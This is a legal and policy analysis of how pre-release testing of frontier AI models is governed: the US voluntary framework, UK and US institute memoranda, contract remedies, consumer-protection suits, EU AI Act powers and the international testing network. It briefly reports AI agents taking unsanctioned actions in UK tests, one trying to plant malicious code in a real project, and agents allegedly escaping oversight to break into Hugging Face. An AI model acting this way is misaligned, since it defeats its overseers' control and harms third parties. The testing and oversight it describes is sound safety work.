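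The framework covers only "covered frontier models", which the government identifies using classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out or assist with cyber-attacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. The director of the US National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check on mistakes.

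Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials had finished the framework by 3 August, but that a White House official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The next day the White House presented the framework to a group of companies, which agreed to take part.

The best account of the framework's contents is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that match the state of the art and pose national-security risks, but apparently not open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers are to submit versions as close to release as possible, and the government will keep them in secure environments. The developer's own staff may have only limited access during the review.

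The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". The order calls for confidentiality protections, but a developer whose model leaked could not rely on the order itself in court. The developer would need a signed agreement with the government or a claim under another law.

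The government would have just as much trouble suing a developer that stopped cooperating. A presidential order can direct officials, but it cannot by itself oblige a company to hand over a model. Section 3(c) also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models before release. The companies at the August meeting may have signed something binding, but outsiders cannot tell. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

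Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray made the milder argument that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

The government also has formal powers outside the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, and describes the directive as the first known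 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Section 3(c) does not limit this power, because it applies only to the testing section of the order. The Commerce Department would still need a national-security or similar reason to use export controls, and refusing voluntary testing should not be enough. But a developer that leaves the process loses a chance to reassure officials about a model before release, so leaving is riskier than the wording of the order suggests.

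### Signed agreements with institutes

If the US centre's unpublished agreements with five developers contain a binding promise of access, the government could sue a developer that broke it, but a customer or rival could not, because neither is a party. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer. Members of NIST's consortium can leave on 30 days' notice, and the developers may have negotiated a similar right.

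Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI was already receiving recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The memoranda of understanding that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are expressly non-binding, so a developer could stop cooperating and Britain would have no legal claim against it.

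Access can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the developer's wishes. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for models to be withheld from British testers. Narayan did not rule out legislation when he spoke to the UK Parliament. A developer that withdrew from voluntary testing would strengthen the case for making it compulsory, which may be the main reason to stay.

### Why courts seldom order a test

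If a developer signed a binding agreement and then refused to provide its model, the institute would want a court to order specific performance, which means making the developer do what the contract requires. English and American courts usually reserve this remedy for cases in which money would not be adequate. The institute would easily meet that condition because it cannot buy an unreleased model elsewhere, but it would have more trouble persuading a judge to supervise the developer's cooperation.

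The leading English case concerned a Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre. The tenant, Argyll Stores, had promised in its lease to keep the shop open but closed it in 1995 because it was losing money. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to order Argyll to reopen, so the landlord had to accept damages. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an order to run a business could bring the parties back to court repeatedly to argue about whether the tenant was running it properly. It could also cost the tenant far more than the landlord would gain.

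A judge would have similar concerns about a testing agreement. The judge might be willing to order a developer to hand over a password, but useful testing also requires the developer's engineers to answer questions, repair faulty connections and perhaps remove safeguards. The institute could complain that the engineers were slow, and the developer could reply that the testers' requests were unreasonable.

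Judges would also lack an accepted standard for a proper test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from single models to systems of several cooperating agents, and called the situation "a mess".

Damages are easier to obtain but may be small, because an institute does not sell its results and loses no profit when a test does not happen. If the model later helps criminals attack a hospital, the hospital's losses are not the institute's. The institute might still recover money it wasted in preparation, such as rent for processors it could not use. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal let Anglia Television recover £2,750 in wasted expenses from Robert Reed, an actor who had withdrawn from a television play.

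In exceptional cases, an English court can take away the profit from a broken promise. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs in breach of a lifelong promise not to disclose official information. In 2000 the House of Lords held that the government could claim the money his publisher still owed him. A ministry might argue that a developer had similarly profited by breaking a promise that protected national security. This would be difficult to argue because the judges relied heavily on Blake's position as a former intelligence officer.

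Better drafting could avoid some of these problems. The opera singer Johanna Wagner agreed to sing at one London theatre and nowhere else. In 1852 an English court could not make her sing there, but it forbade her from singing at a rival theatre. A developer could promise not to release a model until an institute had tested it for 30 days. A judge can easily tell whether a company has released a model, so an order to wait would need little supervision. The agreement could also fix a reasonable sum for the developer to pay if it broke its promise. No developer has announced an agreement with such terms, and most would resist giving an institute that much influence over a release date.

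### When the institute fails to test

An institute can break its promise too. It might agree to test a model in June, then cancel the test after two specialists leave, even though the developer has delayed a release until July to wait for the results.

There is a realistic risk that an institute will not carry out tests it has promised. By November 2026 the US centre had lost two directors since April and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Tests can also go wrong. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in July, eWeek reported. In the worst case, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, though the institute found no harm from it. A court would be very reluctant to order an institute to resume experiments that its own staff considered unsafe.

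In the United States, the developer could not get an order of specific performance under its contract, because the Court of Federal Claims generally awards only money. The developer might instead use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a federal district court to order the agency to act. The US Supreme Court limited such orders in 2004, when environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management had not protected public land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The bureau had written in a plan that it would monitor one area. The Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, and that the bureau's statement did not create such a duty. A statement that the US centre will evaluate a model looks much like the bureau's statement.

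A claim for damages would also be difficult. The agreement may require only reasonable efforts or may not provide for payment, and the developer would have to prove that the missing test, rather than its own decision to wait, caused its loss.

English courts cannot order the Crown to perform a contract either, but public law gives a British developer another argument. Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, moved into a care home after her health authority promised she could live there for as long as she chose. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that closing the home would be an unlawful abuse of power. The developer could argue that a minister's clear promise to test its model deserved similar protection. Its case would be weaker, however, because losing an evaluation is less serious than losing a home, and because judges give ministers more freedom in decisions about national security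 and scarce staff. If the minister cancelled the test, the developer could realistically hope for no more than an order to reconsider.

In practice the developer can usually release its model anyway, because none of these voluntary arrangements requires an institute's approval. But it would lose the outside evidence the test might have provided and whatever it had spent waiting.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

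A company that cannot be sued for breaking a promise can sometimes be sued for misleading people about it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose material statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. It paid no penalty then, but the settlement put it under an FTC order that turned its voluntary statements into legal duties. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

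Deception law works best against specific claims, such as "an independent institute tests every model before we release it." A claim like "We take testing seriously" is too vague to be clearly false. Breaking a promise about the future is not deceptive in itself. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or kept advertising it after dropping it. A secret promise misleads no consumers, so deception law adds little to the unpublished testing framework unless a company talks publicly about taking part.

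California has a similar law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the late 1990s Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to universities. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued because he believed the statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the state can penalise if it is misleading. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Since California voters changed the law in 2004, private claimants can sue only if they have lost money or property, but the state's attorney general can sue without such a loss.

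On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this law to sue OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and did not follow its own policies.

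California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The case is about OpenAI's own testing, so it will not decide whether a promise to an institute is enforceable. If California wins its claim about misleading statements, the same argument could apply to a company that falsely claimed an institute had tested its model. The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on what the company promised.

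California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more specific. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements and failure to follow the framework. A developer can change its framework, but must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

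New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also penalises false statements by large developers. Illinois lawmakers have favoured outside audits. Unlike a ban on false statements, an audit duty applies even to a company that says nothing. But it may let the company choose and pay the auditor, so it would not necessarily help a public institute get access. These state laws may not last in their present form. Ropes & Gray noted that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI.

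Government purchasing can create a firmer duty. If an agency bought an AI service on condition that an institute had tested the model, a developer that skipped the test would break its contract with the agency. A developer that knowingly claimed payment while hiding the missing test could also violate the False Claims Act, if the test mattered to the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

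A developer's promise could also matter after an accident. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because their captains, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. A federal appeals court held in 1932 that the tugs should have had radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. If a model caused damage that the promised test would probably have prevented, an injured company could argue that a careful developer would have completed the test. Its argument would be stronger than the barge owners' if most competitors already ran such tests.

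### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

Before then the AI Office had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced an agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

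The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including access to source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline.

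Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. They may first hold a formal discussion, in which the provider can commit to measures of its own. If the Commission accepts these commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for refusing access under Article 92 or failing to carry out a measure it has requested under Article 93. The article does not specifically mention breaking a binding commitment. A provider might argue that it therefore cannot be fined for doing so, but the Commission could formally request the same measure and fine the provider if it did not comply.

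So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of questions covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. More than 30 other companies received questions about training data and copyright. In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a binding commitment under Article 93 or a fine under Article 101.

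The Commission is in its strongest position after a model is released. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, and it generally does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Commission could insist on evaluating a model not yet available in the EU.

### A developer that withdraws two weeks before release

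Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion plans to release a model on 30 June. It gives testers access on 1 June and has said they can keep it for 30 days. After two weeks, the testers discover that the model can bypass a common type of network security. The developer cuts off access on 16 June because it fears that a report will delay the launch.

The White House accord would not help the testers, because it contains no promise of government access. The framework under Executive Order 14409 would probably not help either. It provides for access of *up to* 30 days, so the developer may have needed to give only 15. Officials could ask the developer to reconsider, and the Commerce Department could consider export controls if the discovery raised a serious national-security concern.

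If the tester is the US centre and its agreement is a non-binding memorandum, NIST has no claim. If the agreement is binding and requires 30 days' notice, a notice sent on 16 June does not take effect until 16 July, so the developer is in breach when it releases the model. NIST could sue, but a court would be unlikely to rule before 30 June. If NIST had paid $200,000 to rent processors for the month and could not use them for the second half, it might recover about $100,000, which a company of this size would hardly notice.

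UK AISI would be in much the same position, except that its memoranda are openly non-binding. It could still use what it had learned in the first 15 days. Unless it had agreed to keep the results secret, it could tell the public about the weakness and say that the developer had ended the test early. Even with a confidentiality agreement, it might be able to warn other parts of government. The developer would probably fear disclosure more than a claim for wasted rent.

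The developer's statements to others could cost it more. If its published framework under SB 53 promised that outside evaluators would finish testing every model before release, California could seek up to $1 million. The developer might reply that 15 days counted as a finished test, so the exact wording of the promise would matter. If its launch announcement advertised testing by UK AISI without mentioning that the test ended early, the FTC could call that a misleading half-truth. If it had sold the model to a federal agency for $20 million after falsely certifying that the test was complete, the government could claim up to $60 million plus penalties, provided the model was worthless to the agency without the test.

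The EU could do little before 30 June. Once the developer released the model there, the Commission could request access under Article 92 and fine the developer up to €300 million for refusing. The developer could avoid both by keeping the model out of the EU, but it would lose its European customers. If it released the model and the evaluation confirmed the weakness, the Commission could ask the developer to fix it or withdraw the model from the market. The developer might then offer to fix the weakness and let independent testers check the repair, and the Commission could make that offer binding.

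## Do agreements between national institutes bind governments?

Agreements between national institutes mostly do not bind governments. The British, American, Australian and Canadian institutes cooperate under memoranda of understanding and similar texts, and their international network began with a statement of intent. If a government abandons one of these, its partners may stop cooperating in return, but they have no legal claim against it.

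### Treaty or memorandum?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates rights and duties under international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains most of the rules, a document can be a treaty whatever its title. Britain is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

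In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a two-page "Memorandum of Understanding" about their claims to the seabed. When Somalia later sued Kenya over their maritime boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum obliged them to settle the dispute another way. The International Court of Justice held in 2017 that the memorandum was a binding treaty, partly because its terms brought it into force on signature. The court nevertheless rejected Kenya's argument because it found that the memorandum did not commit the two states to a different method of settlement.

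Foreign ministries therefore choose their words carefully in non-binding texts. British officials avoid the word "agreement", according to a guide to UK practice on the Council of Europe's website. They write "will" instead of "shall", "participants" instead of "parties" and "come into operation" instead of "enter into force". Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, gives its officials a similar list.

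Registration with the UN is another sign that an agreement is binding. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice. Governments do not normally register memoranda that they regard as non-binding. The treaties section of Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade does not keep a collection of them, and the responsible agency keeps the signed original.

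Registration does not settle whether a document is a treaty, however. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute, and Qatar registered them six months later. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments that both states had accepted, whatever the minister had intended.

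A clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitrator also suggests that an agreement is a treaty, since neither would have much to decide if the parties had no legal duties. Memoranda usually provide only for talks to settle disputes. But the absence of a disputes clause proves little, because many treaties have none.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is preparing guidance on non-binding agreements. According to Fife's *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), its drafting committee has defined them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The committee included "as such" because these agreements can still have consequences. For example, they may help a court interpret a treaty, or they may bind a participant under national law. If Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and Korea's ETRI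 signed a research agreement with a confidentiality clause, it would normally be a contract that a national court could enforce, even though neither state had made a treaty.

### The American and British memoranda

On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on cooperation between their countries' AI safety institutes. Neither was an obvious signatory for a treaty. In Britain, only the foreign secretary is responsible for concluding treaties, even when another department negotiates them, according to the UK government's *UK Treaties*.

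The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum. The institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information, but only as national laws and their contracts allow. So if a developer's agreement with UK AISI bars the institute from sharing test results, the memorandum gives the American centre no right to see them.

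The summary does not mention legal effect, so this has to be inferred from the wording. "Intend to" strongly suggests that the text is non-binding. The US Department of Commerce's press release is weak evidence of a legal duty because its statement that the partnership would "take effect immediately" is about when work will begin, although the phrase sounds more like a treaty.

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. More recently the UK institute has been the more productive partner, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from the US centre, which has less than a third of UK AISI's staff.

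In September 2025, the two governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and includes plans for the institutes to improve measurement methods and exchange staff. It leaves existing agreements, including the 2024 memorandum, unchanged.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* provides that it "is not intended to constitute or create any legally binding obligations". It also commits neither government to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on a date.

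The US suspended its technology deal with the UK in December 2025 without waiting 180 days. British officials said the US had been seeking concessions on unrelated trade matters, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wanted "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal resumed.

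The memorandum has no procedure for suspension. Under a treaty, Britain could have argued that the US had no right to stop without following the agreed steps. Even then, the US could have replied that the memorandum was to take effect alongside substantive progress on a wider trade deal.

Neither memorandum, as published, promises British testers access to American models, so Britain had no commitment to cite when the White House reportedly interrupted that access in September 2026. Britain regained access by lobbying. Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

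In the United States, a 2022 amendment requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of any non-binding document that could significantly affect foreign policy, and to publish most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The chair or most senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee can also make a document subject to this rule by writing to the Secretary.

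Documents signed under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt from this law's requirement to report to Congress. The National Security Agency, which decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409, is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, so it would probably not have to report a testing arrangement with a foreign partner.

### When an official had no power to sign

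Suppose the heads of the American and British institutes sign a document under which each "shall" give the other its test results within 30 days. The document enters into force on signature and requires arbitration of disputes. A year later, the US refuses to share a result and says the head of its institute had no power to make a treaty.

The US would have a good argument that the agreement does not bind it. International law presumes that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries. Other officials generally need written authority or a settled practice showing that their government meant them to sign. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, an unauthorised signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Britain would have to show that the US had confirmed the agreement, perhaps by following it for a year.

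If the US Secretary of State had signed the same document, the US would have to rely on Article 46, which is much harder to satisfy. Under that article, a state that has agreed to a treaty can escape it only if its consent violated a fundamentally important domestic rule on who may make treaties, and the violation was manifest, meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

Nigeria failed on the second condition. In 1975 its head of state, General Gowon, signed a declaration with Cameroon's president that fixed part of their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that its constitution had required the Supreme Military Council to approve the declaration. In 2002 the International Court of Justice accepted that such a rule is fundamental, but held that the violation was not manifest because other governments could assume that a head of state had the power to sign, and they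 have no general duty to keep track of constitutional developments abroad.

American domestic law puts this risk on the other party, as it did when the Merrills claimed on their crop insurance. Under Article 46 the state itself normally bears the risk, since other governments cannot be expected to resolve its constitutional arguments. Britain could argue that any violation was not obvious, because US presidents regularly make binding agreements without the Senate's approval and American lawyers disagree about the limits of this power.

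Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply to the 2024 and 2025 memoranda because it concerns when a state can invalidate its consent to be bound by a treaty, and the governments never gave that consent.

### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which governments signed in May 2024. Signing did not guarantee membership. According to CSIS, Italy and Germany both signed but were not included when the American secretaries of commerce and state announced in September that Kenya would be the last member for the time being.

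At the first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the members signed a mission statement committing them to work together on research, testing and guidance. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that they also discussed their first joint test, which used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and heard announcements of more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The American government's share was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year. A researcher who had signed a grant by then might have had a claim, but the announcement gave nobody a right to the money.

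The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had been its first chair, and the UK became its coordinator at that point, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

No public document sets a membership fee, a voting rule or a notice period. A member that loses interest can send fewer people, skip an exercise or stop replying, and the others can do little except carry on without it. By contrast, an EU regulation binds EuroHPC's members, so they cannot simply disengage.

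The US remains a member of the network. NIST posted the network's early conclusions on automated testing on its website, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), all ten original members were still listed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping logs, making results comparable, and elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

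### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led one of the network's exercises, which examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The published list of participants includes every original member except the United States.

The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi, Korean, English and French, and gave them to two models that anyone can download. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking attempts. A language model judged the replies, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

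The strength of the safeguards varied by language, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The automated judge was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so a developer that used such a judge to check its safeguards worldwide could miss failures that a human speaker would notice. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

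No member had a legal duty to contribute to this work, but each had a reason to. Kenya, for example, has more interest than most countries in how a chatbot behaves in Kiswahili, and it gained from the others' methods. Because the models were public, nobody needed a developer's permission or had to share secrets. The incentive to contribute would be weaker if one government had to show the others a dangerous flaw in its own country's leading model before release.

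### Should governments make a binding agreement?

In 2023, Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and colleagues proposed a binding system in which states would create an international AI organisation to check whether each country's regulation met agreed standards. The organisation would certify governments rather than individual companies, and member states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. A government that wanted its companies to keep selling abroad would then have a reason to accept the checks.

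This addresses a weakness in the present arrangements, which depend on the goodwill of the country where the developers are. But it would be very hard to achieve, because a system without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, and the other members would have to restrict trade with both. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected centralised international control of AI.

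The US government has also defended informal agreements in general, telling the International Law Commission in 2025 that they let states cooperate with "minimal procedural or other requirements" when legal duties are unnecessary. Senate consent to a treaty requires a two-thirds vote, while two institutes can revise a testing plan quickly. Since methods for testing AI are still changing, a treaty that fixed a particular test could soon be out of date.

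In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommended a programme that needs no treaty. The network would focus on urgent problems where institutes achieve more together than separately, and seek consensus on some safety practices, particularly companies' own safety frameworks.

Governments have recently chosen more informal cooperation, even when their public language is stronger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In the partnership they renewed the following month, Canada and Britain promised regular exchanges on new risks but agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Under their memorandum of May 2026, Britain and Australia "aim to" share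 information and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

The argument for informality is stronger for test methods than for warnings. If one institute finds that a model can break into hospital systems, other governments need to know quickly, and the duty to tell them would not go out of date when the tests changed. States accepted a similar duty after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They adopted it that September, and it came into force in October.

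## Who directs these institutes, and what would a founding statute change?

No statute creates the US centre, so the officials above it can rename it, replace its director and decide what it publishes without asking Congress, and they did all three in 2025 and 2026. The British institute has no founding statute either, but ministers there have mostly used their control to enlarge it.

### Two new names and three directors

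In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its testing work but gained new tasks. One of these, which NIST still lists, was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The centre had its present name by October 2026, probably because of an executive order in which President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. The centre's tasks hardly changed this time, and NIST mostly replaced "AI" with "SI".

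Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

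### What the centre may publish

In May 2026 the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials soon told it to take the announcement down. This did not cancel the agreements, because each side's rights depend on what it signed. But the announcement was the best public evidence of the agreements' unpublished terms.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing before release. The centre continued testing. Some officials saw the instruction as part of a contest over who would evaluate models, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished by the Hindustan Times). Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the evaluations to give more weight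 to security. OpenAI supported the centre and called for it to have more resources.

The stop was not complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which the centre must have finished after the reported instruction. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models because exposing their weaknesses doesn't embarrass American companies, but nobody has announced one. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

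The centre also had little influence on the most important decision of the summer, the Commerce Department's export controls in June. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the department imposed them, but Transformer found that the test results barely affected the outcome. Presidential advisers and cabinet members made the decision among themselves.

### Has the centre left NIST?

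In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed this to The Information, a technology news site, which also reported that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

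On 8 November the Associated Press said in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

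The centre still appears to be part of NIST, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The same article refers to NIST as the centre's parent institute, and NIST's head runs the centre. In late November the centre's page was still on NIST's website and described its work with other NIST organisations.

The distinction matters to a developer because the power to sign agreements belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. A White House adviser cannot use that power, even if the centre's staff follow his instructions. If the centre really left NIST, either NIST would have to keep signing for it or another statute would have to allow it to sign. A company that negotiates with the three officials after they move should therefore still ask for NIST's signature.

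### The two budgets

Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computer systems. The centre is spending the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million this year.

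The Associated Press put the centre's funding at about an eighth of the British institute's, and Transformer put it at just over a sixth. The figures differ mainly because the first leaves out the loan. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

A loan is a weak basis for an institution because it provides money for a fixed period and may have to be repaid from later budgets, when the centre will also need money to keep its staff.

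### What the House bill would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) is the proposal closest to the centre's present form. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish the centre inside NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, and to appoint a director within three months.

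The bill would require the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies that develop or evaluate advanced systems. The agreements would cover classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST can probably make such agreements already, so the main gain would be legal certainty. The statute would mention testing AI models explicitly, so the authority to do it would no longer have to be inferred from NIST's general functions.

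The bill would not let the centre compel anyone, and it expressly bars the director from regulating or enforcing. It would also protect companies that cooperate. The director would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. The existing AI statute gives developers no such protection.

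The director could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that the law treats as foreign adversaries. This would give cooperation with UK AISI a clear basis in American law, though it would not oblige either side to continue.

Several of the bill's provisions address problems the centre had in 2026. In June a presidential memorandum on national security left it out of a passage on AI threats. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. Only Congress could change the centre's legal name, although a president could presumably tell officials to use another one in public.

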